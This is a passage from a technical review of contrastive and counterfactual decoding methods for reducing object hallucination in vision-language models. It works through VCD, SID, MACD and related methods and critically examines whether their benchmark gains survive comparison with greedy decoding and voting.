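The method always keeps the first sentence and cuts the caption at the first later sentence whose score is below a threshold. With the threshold of 0.25 used for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later sentence is kept only if the image makes its tokens at least about 28% more probable on average.

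The share of captions with an invented object fell by half, from 21.9% to 10.9%, but the invented share of object mentions fell only from 7.1% to 5.8%, as one would expect if much of the gain came from writing less. Invented objects were also more common later in the captions, making up 4.1% of mentions in the first sentence and 17.9% from the fourth sentence on. Even cutting captions short without checking them would therefore lower both rates.

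At the strictest threshold, 6.5% of captions contained an invented object. Among first sentences that mentioned any object, 6.7% contained an invented one, so keeping only the first sentence would have done about as well without any check. SPICE, which measures similarity to human-written captions, rose from 21.4 to 22.2 at the usual threshold. This does not rule out a loss of detail, because COCO's human captions are short. A fairer test would compare the method with captions randomly cut to the same lengths.

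## How contrastive and counterfactual decoding work

Contrastive decoding can correct some of the systematic errors that remain after voting, because it changes which answer is most probable. At each token, it runs the model on the real input and on an altered version with weaker visual evidence, then lowers the scores of tokens that score highly on the altered version. This reduces the influence of the language prior. The method does not help when the model misreads the image, and it can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

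### From two models to two images

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the method for text. They compared a large language model, the "expert", with a small one, the "amateur", and favored the tokens with the largest difference in log probability:

log p_expert(v) − log p_amateur(v)

Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so subtracting the amateur's scores penalizes these errors. In one example, greedy decoding with the expert kept repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu". The correct continuation, "1961", had a probability of only 10%, but it ranked first after the subtraction.

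Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) uses one VLM in both roles. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues ran the model on the real image and on a copy with random noise added in many small steps until little of the picture remained. They reasoned that a model given almost no visual information would rely on its language prior. For an image of a black banana, "black" had the highest logit (16.72, against 11.27 for "yellow"), but with the noised image, "yellow" had the highest (14.74, against 12.57 for "black").

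### VCD at one token

If zᵥ is the logit of token v with the real image and z′ᵥ its logit with the noised image, VCD gives the token the score

sᵥ = (1 + α) zᵥ − α z′ᵥ

and applies softmax to these scores. The number α sets the strength of the contrast. Leng and colleagues used α = 1, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

In the earlier fork example, the model wrongly gives "Yes" a probability of 60%. Suppose the noise makes it lean further towards "Yes", because tables with plates usually have forks. With α = 1, the calculation is:

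| | Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 2.0 | 1.6 | 60% |
| Noised image | 2.3 | 1.1 | 77% |
| VCD | 2 × 2.0 − 2.3 = 1.7 | 2 × 1.6 − 1.1 = 2.1 | 40% |

The most probable answer is now "No".

The change depends on how far apart the two answers are in each run. If d is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" with the real image, and d′ is the same difference with the noised image, the difference under VCD is

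d + α(d − d′)

With α = 1, VCD therefore changes a "Yes" to a "No" only if d′ is more than twice d. In the example, d is 0.4 and d′ is 1.2, so the answer changes to "No". If d′ were 0.6, "Yes" would still have a probability of 55%.

The formula does not depend on which answer is right. If the photograph did contain a fork and the model produced the same logits, VCD would change a correct "Yes" to "No". VCD can also make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose the model mistakes a shadow for a fork, giving a d of 1.0 with the picture and a d′ of 0.2 without it. VCD would raise the probability of the wrong "Yes" from 73% to 86%.

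Accuracy alone is a poor measure of hallucination on POPE, because it can rise even when a model invents more objects. On COCO images, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy over a single random sample from 83.3% to 87.7% on random questions, from 81.9% to 85.4% on popular ones, and from 79.0% to 80.9% on adversarial ones. On the adversarial questions, the model found more of the objects that were present, but the published precision and recall imply that its rate of wrong "yes" answers about absent objects rose from 15% to 22%. VCD also made InstructBLIP more accurate, but in that case the rate of wrong "yes" answers fell, from 27% to 20%.

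### The plausibility constraint

Subtraction can give a high score to a token that makes no sense. In an example from Li, Holtzman and colleagues, the expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both values are negligible, but their ratio is so large that "NetMessage" got the highest contrast score. Subtraction can also give a low score to an obvious token. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its contrast score was close to zero and a worse token could have scored higher.

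The plausibility constraint addresses both problems by allowing only tokens that satisfy

p(v) ≥ β · maxᵤ p(u)

where p is the probability with the real input. VCD uses β = 0.1, so a token stays in the running if it is at least a tenth as probable as the top token. In the fork example, both answers pass easily. A stray token with a logit of −3 for the real image and −9 for the noised one would score 2 × (−3) + 9 = 3 and beat both, but its original probability is only 0.4%, so the constraint removes it.

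On a yes/no question, the constraint also limits which errors VCD can correct. If one answer has a probability above 1/(1 + β), or about 91% with the usual β, the constraint removes the other answer and the contrast has no effect. For example, if a model assigns 95% probability to "yes" when asked about a fork that isn't in the image, it will still answer "yes" with VCD.

The constraint can raise accuracy without any contrast. If a model gives the right answer 92% probability, a random sample is wrong 8% of the time, but with the constraint the model always gives the right answer. Part of VCD's gain over random sampling could come from this.

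In *Self-Introspective Decoding*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested VCD without the constraint, again with LLaVA-1.5 and random sampling. Removing the constraint lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 83.3% on random POPE questions and from 80.9% to 76.2% on adversarial ones. Ordinary sampling scored 84.9% and 78.7%, so in this test the contrast alone reduced accuracy.

### The link to counterfactual inference

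VCD can also be written as a correction to the original probabilities. Rearranging its score and leaving out the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 gives

p_VCD(v) ∝ exp(zᵥ + α(zᵥ − z′ᵥ))
= exp(zᵥ) · exp(α(zᵥ − z′ᵥ))
∝ p(v) · [p(v) / p′(v)]^α

where p′ is the probability with the noised image. The first factor is the original probability. The second is above 1 if the real image makes the token more probable than the noised one does, and below 1 if it makes the token less probable. For the fork, "Yes" gets 0.60 × (0.60/0.77) = 0.47 and "No" gets 0.40 × (0.40/0.23) = 0.70. Dividing each by their sum gives 40% and 60%, as before.

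*Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this rearrangement to connect VCD with earlier research on visual question answering. The systems in that research chose from a fixed list of answers and often relied on the question alone. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that answering "tennis" to every question about sport was right about 40% of the time on one early benchmark.

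Niu and colleagues asked what a system would have answered if it had read the question but not seen the image. Let Z(q, v) be the score of an answer given question q and image v, and let an asterisk mark a missing input. Their full model also has a term for the combined information from both inputs, which is omitted here. The calculation has three steps:

1. The total effect of the question and image is Z(q, v) − Z(q\*, v\*).
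2. The direct effect of the question is Z(q, v\*) − Z(q\*, v\*).
3. Subtracting the second from the first leaves Z(q, v) − Z(q, v\*).

The system then returns the answer with the largest remaining effect. VCD's term zᵥ − z′ᵥ has the same form, but uses a noised image instead of omitting the image.

However, VCD multiplies the original probability by this effect, while Niu and colleagues' system selects by the effect alone. Suppose "Yes" leads "No" by 2.0 with the real image and by 2.5 without it. Selecting by the effect alone gives "No", because the image lowered the lead. VCD with α = 1 still gives "Yes", with a lead of 1.5. VCD gets closer to selecting by the effect alone as α increases.

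Keeping the original probability also preserves the useful part of the language prior. Niu and colleagues distinguish harmful bias, such as the assumption that bananas are yellow, from helpful context, such as the fact that the answer to a "what color" question should be a color.

Niu and colleagues' method raised one system's accuracy from 39.7% to 49.7% on VQA-CP v2, a test set whose common answers differ from those in the training data. On the ordinary VQA v2 test, accuracy hardly changed, from 63.5% to 63.7%. These gains are not evidence for VCD, because they trained a separate question-only branch and learned a constant to represent the missing inputs, whereas VCD involves no training. A VLM's response to noise may also differ from its answer without an image.

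### Other ways to build the comparison

*CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark for contrastive decoding, uses one general formula for VCD and several related methods, which differ mainly in how they alter the input. Instruction Contrastive Decoding, for example, changes the prompt but not the image, as described in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026). One such prompt is "You are a confused object detector." ConVis, which Wang, Xu and colleagues include in their survey, uses an image generator to turn a hallucinated caption back into a picture.

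**M3ID**, the method that Favero and colleagues built on their measure of the image's influence, removes the image altogether. It also strengthens the contrast as the text grows, to offset the fading influence of the image. In place of a fixed α, the weight at token t is

wₜ = e^(λt) − 1

With λ = 0.02, the weight is 0.2 at the 10th token, 1.7 at the 50th and 6.4 at the 100th. M3ID skips the correction when the top token's probability is above a threshold, to avoid penalizing obvious words such as "the".

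For captions from LLaVA-7B, M3ID reduced the share of object mentions that were invented from 8.1% to 5.9% and raised the share of real objects covered from 53.3% to 55.1%. Contrastive decoding with a fixed weight, which also compares against the model's output without the image, reached 6.3% and 55.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the contrast itself rather than from M3ID's growing weight.

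Making the correction too strong was harmful. With λ = 0.1, the invented share was 7.2% and coverage fell to 45.5%. Favero and colleagues note that in a picture of a man with a dog on a leash, the model might leave out the man, because the text alone makes him easy to predict.

**SID** (Self-Introspective Decoding) weakens the image inside the model. A VLM represents an image as a sequence of visual tokens. In the altered run, Huo and colleagues let the first few layers process all the visual tokens, then kept only the 10% that received the least attention. For a question about a cup in the foreground, the remaining tokens came mostly from the background. Removing every visual token after the first layer worked less well.

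Huo and colleagues argue that adding noise to the whole image may not produce the errors the model tends to make. They found that models often still favored the right answer when the input was noised, so subtracting those logits penalized the right answer too. Their method, SID, depended less on the plausibility constraint than VCD did. Without the constraint, SID's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.2% on random POPE questions and from 82.6% to 82.2% on adversarial ones.

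SID is also faster than VCD, because the later layers have fewer tokens to process. A run on POPE's adversarial questions took 494 seconds with ordinary decoding, 904 with VCD and 668 with SID. SIRA, a newer method described in *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026), also avoids a second full run by splitting the computation into two branches inside the model.

These methods correct each token separately. If a caption already mentions a fork, that word is in the text for both runs, so the contrast does not remove it. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) similarly argues that contrastive methods correct each step locally but do not keep a long response tied to the image.

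### MACD and counterfactual video

MACD, which Xiao and Zhou presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, chooses which parts of a video to hide for each question. It works as follows:

1. An object detector finds objects in each frame and links them over time, so that each object has a mask that follows it through the clip. The method also creates masks for frames.
2. Each mask starts with a strength r of 0.75, where 0 hides nothing and 1 applies the full mask.
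3. The model receives the masked video and the question, and the method measures how well the model predicts the question's own words.
4. Gradient ascent changes the mask strengths in the direction that makes this prediction worse.
5. Strengths above 0.75 become 1 and those below 0.75 become 0.
6. The model answers using VCD's formula and plausibility constraint, with the masked video in place of the noised image.

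The loss in step 3 is the average negative log probability of the N question tokens, and step 4 moves r uphill on it:

L(r) = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(qₙ | masked video, q₁ … qₙ₋₁)

r ← r + η ∂L/∂r

Here η is the step size, and the model's weights do not change. If the question is "What is the beluga doing to the child?", hiding the beluga should make the word "beluga" harder to predict, so the beluga's mask gets stronger. The main tests used a single step of gradient ascent. Because of the rounding, even a tiny change in strength then switches a mask fully on or off, so only the direction of the change matters.

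Xiao and Zhou use the question because the right answer is unknown at this stage and the model's first answer might be a hallucination. But the objects that help predict the question are not always the evidence needed to answer it. For example, EventHallusion's Misleading clips come with questions about events that never happened, so the video may contain nothing that makes the question easier to predict.

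Human raters compared MACD's masks with random masks of the same size on 50 videos, scoring how well each hid the relevant evidence while leaving the rest visible. MACD's masks averaged 3.1 out of 5, and the random masks averaged 2.4. Only 38% of MACD's masks scored 4 or higher.

The table shows accuracy on EventHallusion in percent.

| Model | Baseline | VCD | SID | MACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 60 | 72 | 72 | 82 |
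| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 62 | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44 | 55 | 38 | 61 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 36 | 49 | 46 | 65 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72 | 72 | 66 | 79 |
| InternVL3-8B | 35 | 37 | 42 | 61 |

MACD scored highest with all six models, beating VCD by an average of 12 points. In Xiao and Zhou's separate voting test, however, MACD alone did not improve Qwen2.5-VL-3B's results.

The baselines' precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 70% of the questions had the same right answer, presumably "yes". Always giving that answer would achieve about 70% accuracy, more than MACD achieved with three of the six models. Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. InternVL3-8B's precision and recall with MACD imply an accuracy of about 52%, not the reported 61%, while those for Qwen3-VL-2B imply about 86%, not 82%.

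MACD sometimes raised accuracy without reducing invented events. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised recall from 31% to 57%, but if "yes" is the positive answer, the rate of wrong "yes" answers also rose, from about 24% to 29%. A separate test with Qwen2.5-VL-3B is better evidence that MACD reduces hallucination. On POPE-style questions about objects in some of the videos, MACD cut wrong "yes" answers about absent objects from 40% to 17%.

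Choosing the masks for each video seems to matter. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the full method reached 71% accuracy, while fixed mask strengths gave 61%, about the same as the baseline. Replacing the masks with learned noise gave 65% to 67%.

### How much depends on tuning

Xiao and Zhou tuned α and β separately for each benchmark. For EventHallusion, they used α = 2.6 and β = 0.0036. They used β = 0.5 for both MVBench, a general video test (α = 1.0), and Perception Test, which covers skills such as memory and physical reasoning (α = 1.5). The two values of β have very different effects on a yes/no question. With β = 0.0036, the contrast can overturn an answer that the model gives a probability of up to 99.6%, while with β = 0.5 it cannot overturn any answer above 67%.

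For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on EventHallusion, MACD's accuracy ranged from 54% to 61% as β varied between 0.003 and 0.006, although the MACD paper reports that nearby settings give similar results. VCD scored 55%, so some nearby settings would have removed MACD's advantage. According to the paper, the settings were chosen on separate validation questions, but their scores in the tuning table match the main results exactly, so the table probably shows test scores.

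Xiao and Zhou also report tuning VCD and SID with the same search they used for MACD, but VCD's results on Perception Test are hard to reconcile with this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63% without contrast and 34% with VCD. The search included β = 1, which normally leaves only the top token and so turns the contrast off. MACD scored 61% at that setting, and VCD should have scored about the same. The comparison may therefore understate what a well-tuned VCD can do.

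### What the methods need compared with voting

Voting requires only finished answers, so it works through an ordinary text interface, even with closed models. VCD and M3ID require the logits at every step and control over which token comes next. An interface that returns the probabilities of the top few tokens might be enough to contrast two one-word answers, but not to write a caption with these methods. SID also requires access to the model's layers, and MACD requires gradients, which in practice means having the model's weights.

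VCD and M3ID run the model twice per token, while voting over k answers requires generating k full responses. MACD adds a detector and at least one gradient step. Xiao and Zhou found that MACD increased the time per question from 409 to 554 milliseconds and peak memory from 7.2 to 11.6 gigabytes.

Unlike voting, contrastive decoding changes the model's probabilities. In the fork example, VCD makes "No" the more probable answer, but a single random sample is still wrong four times in ten. Greedy decoding would always pick "No" in one pass, so voting would not improve the answer here.

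## Whether contrastive decoding does more than greedy decoding

Much of the reported gain from VCD and similar methods disappears when they are compared with greedy decoding instead of random sampling. In a 2025 test on POPE's COCO images, VCD with greedy decoding was about as accurate as greedy decoding alone, and it made the model report more objects that were not there. Some newer methods favor real objects over invented ones, but most of their published gains are also measured against random sampling.

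### The gain from removing randomness

POPE requires a one-word answer, so random sampling mostly adds errors on questions where the model's preferred answer is right. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports that on COCO images, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 85.5% over the three POPE settings with greedy decoding and 82.1% with sampling. A method that makes sampling less random can therefore gain up to 3.4 points without changing any of the model's preferred answers. Leng and colleagues measured VCD's original gains against a single random sample.

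One way VCD reduces randomness is through its plausibility constraint, which removes the less likely answer when the model is confident. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the model gives "No" a probability of 91.2% when asked about a cell phone that is not in the image. With the constraint, it always answers "No".

The subtraction can also reduce randomness. If two answers have equal logits with the noised image, VCD with α = 1 doubles the gap between their logits with the original image, exactly as a temperature of 0.5 would.

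Yin and colleagues also tested the constraint without the contrast. On the COCO questions, sampling averaged 82.1%, sampling with only the constraint 83.8%, and sampling with full VCD 84.9%. The constraint alone accounted for about 60% of VCD's gain. On images from GQA, another collection used in the larger version of POPE, it accounted for about three quarters. The paper's claim that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain is too strong. However, plain greedy decoding beat sampling with VCD on both collections, and it needs only one run of the model.

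### A one-way shift towards "yes"

Yin and colleagues compared VCD with regular decoding using greedy decoding for both, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences. They found that VCD mostly changed answers from "No" to "Yes". Whether this helps depends on whether the model already answers "Yes" too often or too rarely. On COCO's random questions, where half the correct answers are "Yes", LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" only 39% of the time. VCD raised this share to 46% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On GQA's adversarial questions, the share was already 54%. VCD raised it to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

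The shift comes from the noised image. In the earlier fork example, noise made the model lean further towards "Yes", as the reasoning behind VCD predicts. On POPE, noise usually made it lean towards "No". With noised images, the model answered "Yes" to 28% of COCO's random questions, apparently because the noise hid the objects. In another example, its count of uncut fruits fell from four to three, two and zero as the noise increased. VCD subtracts the noised image's scores, so when they lean towards "No", the answer shifts towards "Yes", whether or not the object is there.

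Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that produce more "yes" answers without contrastive decoding, to show how little a higher POPE score might mean. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close.

The table shows results in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO images, with greedy decoding throughout. The last two columns are for adversarial questions and are calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers.

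| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Present objects found | Wrong "yes" about absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 76 | 9 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85 | 21 |
| SID | 87.9 | 85.1 | 82.3 | 80 | 16 |
| Prompt asking for "yes" | 87.6 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 78 | 10 |
| "Yes" on close calls | 89.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 | 84 | 17 |

Averaged over the three settings, VCD scored less than 0.1 points above greedy decoding, while answering "Yes" on close calls scored 1.3 points above it. VCD found more of the objects that were present, but it also more than doubled the rate of wrong "yes" answers on adversarial questions. On GQA and A-OKVQA images, where the model is less biased towards "No", both methods averaged two to three points below greedy decoding.

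The similar scores show that a model can score higher on POPE without hallucinating less. They do not prove that VCD works like a sham method, since two methods can reach the same accuracy by changing different answers.

### Conflicting results with greedy decoding

*Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (Huo, 2025), a thesis by the lead author of the SID paper, reports different results for the same model and image collection. In the random setting, VCD and Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD), which alters the prompt, both beat ordinary sampling by two to three points. With greedy decoding, however, they scored 87.8% and 87.9%, about a point below the 88.8% for greedy decoding alone. In the adversarial setting, greedy decoding scored 79.3% alone, 80.9% with VCD, 80.2% with ICD and 83.3% with SID.

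Huo concludes that contrast helps with confusing objects but slightly disrupts easy decisions. For VCD, Yin and colleagues found the reverse in both settings. In the random setting, the results may differ because the model missed fewer objects with greedy decoding in Huo's test, and so had less to gain from a shift towards "yes". With greedy decoding, it found 76% of the present objects in Yin and colleagues' test, while Huo's scores imply about 87%.

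The adversarial gains are harder to interpret. POPE's questions about objects present in the image are the same in every setting, so a method should find the same share of those objects each time. In Yin and colleagues' results, VCD found 85% in all three settings. The accuracy and F1 scores in Huo's thesis imply that VCD found 89% in the random setting and 81% in the adversarial one, and that SID found 91% and 79%. Something besides the choice of absent objects seems to have differed between the runs.

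### Does the correction depend on the error?

A method that suppresses hallucinations should lower the score of "Yes" more when the object is absent than when it is present. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, an audit from July 2026, tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. For each question, it measured how much contrastive decoding with α = 1 changed the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No".

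They then compared these shifts across the questions the model answered "yes". In the VCD run, 257 of these answers were wrong and 3,453 were right. Separation in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong "yes" gets a less favorable shift than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 means the shift is unrelated to hallucination.

| Method | Average shift, wrong "yes" | Average shift, right "yes" | Separation | Wrong "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" |
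|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +3.32 | +3.60 | 0.52 | 96.5% |
| ICD | −0.17 | −0.06 | 0.64 | 25.7% |
| SID | +1.61 | +3.11 | 0.69 | 79.7% |

VCD made nearly all the hallucinated answers more likely. ICD's shifts were usually in the right direction but tiny compared with the model's median lead of 3.16. SID distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, so the audit's conclusion that the correction is unrelated to hallucination is too strong for that method. However, SID still strengthened four out of five hallucinations.

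To check that the test could detect a real effect, the researchers also ran it on an artificial correction designed to make "Yes" less likely when the object was probably absent. The separation was 0.89.

A simple classifier could detect the object's presence quite reliably from the model's internal state at layer 8, so the model had the information it needed. But the altered runs kept much of the same information, and subtraction cancels whatever an altered run shares with the original. This overlap was clearest for ICD, which leaves the image unchanged.

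A further control replaced the contrast with a constant, adding the same number to the "Yes" lead on every question. Greedy decoding scored 85.5%, VCD 85.0% and SID 85.9%. Replacing each method's shifts with their average raised VCD's score to 86.5% and SID's to 86.4%, but lowered ICD's by 0.1 points. The best constant reached 86.9%, but finding it required the right answers, while calculating the averages did not. In this test, SID therefore improved slightly on greedy decoding, but a uniform shift towards "yes" improved on it more.

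### Captions on three models

A shift towards "yes" cannot explain results on captions, so the July 2026 audit also ran CHAIR on 500 images with three models. The table shows the percentage of captions with an invented object. VCD and SID both include the plausibility constraint.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
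| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with only the constraint | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

In every comparison but one of the six, SID on LLaVA, the constraint did better without the contrast. Greedy decoding had the lowest rate for every model, but the comparison is uneven because VCD and SID used sampling. When Yin and colleagues ran both methods with greedy decoding in a separate test, VCD raised the share of captions with an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%, and SID raised it to 24.9%.

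At its usual β of 0.1, the constraint can help without reproducing greedy decoding, probably mainly by removing unlikely words. In the audit's test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the vocabulary overlap between a sampled answer and the greedy one was 0.34 without the constraint and 0.41 with it, where 1 means the same set of tokens. The overlap reached 0.97 only when β was 1.

The audit also replaced the contrast with random noise of similar average and spread, while keeping the constraint. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, 51.4% of captions contained an invented object when the noise was based on VCD's values, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. Noise based on SID's values gave 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID itself. The contrast was no better than noise at reducing this percentage.

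The evidence on individual words is less clear. VCD, SID and ICD all raised the scores of more than half of the invented objects that appeared in the captions. The audit cites this as a sign that the methods do not target hallucinations. But raising a word's score makes it more likely to be chosen only if competing words gain less, and the sample is skewed because words whose scores rise are more likely to appear in a caption.

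A broader analysis covered object words among the top ten candidates at each step. SID's average adjustment was higher for real objects than for invented ones in all three models, for example 1.08 against 0.43 in InternVL3-8B. VCD's adjustments hardly differed between the two. SID may therefore carry some useful information that the final scores do not show.

### What CONCOR measures

*CONCOR*, a benchmark from November 2026, measures whether contrast favors real objects over invented ones in the same decision. Its main test has 2,000 COCO images, each with a multiple-choice question about which one of five objects is visible. The four absent objects include ones that often appear in similar scenes, an unrelated object and a random one.

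For a present object g and an absent object h, the benchmark calculates

margin = (z_g − z′_g) − (z_h − z′_h)

where z is the logit with the normal input and z′ the logit with the altered input. Contrastive decoding changes the present object's lead by α times this margin. The researchers read the logits before applying any constraint, and because every option names an object, a general preference for "yes" cannot affect the result.

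The test included AvisC, a method whose altered run keeps only the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | Average margin | Questions with a positive margin | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | n/a | n/a | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
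| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD favored the absent objects on most questions, which supports its critics. The SID and AvisC results are evidence against the broader claim that contrast contains no useful signal. SID corrected 288 answers and introduced 81 errors, while AvisC corrected 255 and introduced 15. This helps explain why a stronger contrast improved AvisC but harmed SID. Both methods also had positive average margins on the other three models tested. ICD was less reliable, and with InstructBLIP-13B it lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%.

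The accuracy gains do not show how these methods compare with greedy decoding, because the baseline used sampling at a temperature of 1. A positive margin can replace a wrong answer that the model ranked first, but it can also make the model more likely to sample an answer it already ranked first. A question counted as correct if the model answered it correctly in at least three of five option orders, which would remove only some of the randomness.

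The same problem affects the benchmark's evidence from POPE. With sampling, AvisC increased the share of present objects found from 74.4% to 76.0% and reduced wrong "yes" answers from 8.1% to 7.0%. *CONCOR* presents this as suppression of hallucination rather than a shift towards "yes", which would have raised both rates. But in the July 2026 audit, which used the same model and image collection, greedy decoding alone found 76.7% of the present objects, with 5.7% wrong "yes" answers. Removing sampling noise could therefore account for AvisC's improvement.

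A large margin did not guarantee better captions either. Without contrastive decoding, 46.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's sampled descriptions on AMBER contained a hallucination, compared with 48.0% with AvisC and 39.0% with SID. SID's descriptions also covered slightly more real objects, so its lower rate did not come from leaving them out. AvisC's higher rate may come partly from the wording of its descriptions. When the ordinary model continued the opening of an AvisC description instead of its own, its hallucination rate rose from 21.3% to 23.3%.

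### Choosing the altered image by the question

Newer methods are designed to make the altered image more informative. *Self-Aug* (Im, Ali and Gupta, 2025) has the model choose one of six changes to the image based on the question, such as masking part of it, inverting its colors or flipping it vertically. It also replaces the fixed plausibility constraint with one that becomes stricter when the model is more certain.

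On MME-Perception, a broad test of visual recognition, Self-Aug raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 1,278 with sampling to 1,431. With the ordinary constraint it reached 1,345, so the new constraint accounted for more than half of the gain. Yin and colleagues report 1,282 with sampling and 1,475 with greedy decoding on the same benchmark. Their sampling score is close to the 1,278 above, so they probably used the same model, in which case greedy decoding alone beats Self-Aug.

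The contrast helps stronger models less. With Qwen3-VL-8B, Self-Aug raised POPE accuracy by 0.2 points on COCO images and lowered it by 0.3 points on A-OKVQA images. On MMVP, which tests nine kinds of visual pattern, it raised accuracy from 55.5% with sampling to 60.5%. But with the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, MMVP accuracy was 67.6% on the original images, 68.4% on the altered ones and 67.8% with the contrast. If a model answers just as well from the altered image, subtracting the scores it produces from that image removes as much good information as bad.

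Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Contrast Where It Matters* that the choice of region matters because some hallucinations come from misreading part of the image. In their test, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered "Yes" to 453 of 1,500 adversarial questions about absent objects. For 136 of these errors, they masked another object that had attracted the model's attention. This corrected 23.5% of the 136 answers, while masking an equal area elsewhere corrected 2.2%.

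Simple contrast would make such errors worse if the altered image hid the misleading object, as in the earlier example of a shadow mistaken for a fork. Li and colleagues' method, VEGD, also directs the model's attention to the region most relevant to the question, and when the two runs largely agree, it combines them instead of subtracting one. They report fewer hallucinations on POPE, CHAIR and part of MME. These gains can't be attributed to contrast alone, because VEGD also changes how the model reads the original image.

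MACD, Xiao and Zhou's video method, may be an exception to the one-way shift. It reduced wrong "yes" answers about absent objects, which a shift towards "yes" cannot explain, although a general shift towards "no" could.

### Where the gains overlap with voting

For one-word answers, greedy decoding returns the same answer as a vote over many samples. If contrastive decoding only removes sampling noise, it corrects errors that voting would also correct. In the cell phone example, a single sample is right 91.2% of the time. The plausibility constraint raises this to 100%, and a vote over five samples raises it to 99.4%. Adding the constraint therefore improves the vote by only 0.6 points, compared with 8.8 for a single sample.

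When the vote is small and the question is close, combining VCD with voting can raise accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 60% and the noised image leaves the model undecided. Either VCD or a vote of five would raise the chance of a right answer to just under 70%, while using both would raise it to 83%. But greedy decoding would be right every time, so the whole gain comes from removing sampling noise. If the right answer had a probability of 40%, using both methods would lower accuracy to 17%.

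A shift towards "yes" can add to the gain from voting even with many samples, because it changes which answer is more probable. On a benchmark where the model answers "no" too often, adding contrastive decoding to a vote could therefore raise accuracy while making the model answer "yes" more often for objects that are not there.

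## Combining voting with contrastive or counterfactual decoding

In the one known test that compared ordinary and contrastive decoding, each with and without voting, voting raised accuracy by two points with ordinary decoding and by eight points with MACD, Xiao and Zhou's contrastive method for video. This suggests that voting and contrastive decoding can strengthen each other, but the test was probably small and did not include greedy decoding. In larger experiments, which give indirect evidence, contrastive decoding added at most about three points to the accuracy a large vote would reach.

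A combined method adjusts the token probabilities with contrastive or counterfactual decoding, samples k complete answers from the adjusted probabilities, and returns the most common one. When k is large, this is the answer that is most probable after the adjustment. The adjustment therefore improves on a large vote over unadjusted samples only if it changes which answer is most probable.

### The four-way test

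Xiao and Zhou tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on EventHallusion.

| | Single answer | Vote | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 42% | 44% | 2 points |
| MACD | 42% | 50% | 8 points |
| Gain from MACD | 0 points | 6 points | |

If the separate gains simply added up, the combination would score 42 + 2 + 0 = 44%. It scored 50%, so the interaction, the part that neither method explains alone, is six points:

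50 − 44 − 42 + 42 = 6

Xiao and Zhou conclude that MACD complements voting. They say the four configurations had "the same sampling budget", but they don't report the number of questions, the number of answers per vote, the temperature, whether the model wrote a chain of thought, or whether the single answers were sampled or greedy. They also don't report precision and recall, so it is unclear whether the model invented fewer events or just gave the more common answer more often.

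The scores do not fit the full benchmark. The paper prints one of them as 50.00%, which requires an even number of questions, but the benchmark has 711 questions in total and 409 yes/no questions, and the paper's speed experiment used 193 items. Together, scores of exactly 42%, 44% and 50% require a multiple of 50 questions.

Rounding could also explain the whole percentages, since 81, 85 and 97 right answers out of 193 would round to the same figures. But in a test of learning rates, the paper reports two decimal places, with 61.14% and 60.10% matching 118 and 116 out of 193. Other appendix tests seem to use small subsets. In one, the hallucination rates are 56.2%, 62.5% and 50.0%, which match 9, 10 and 8 out of 16.

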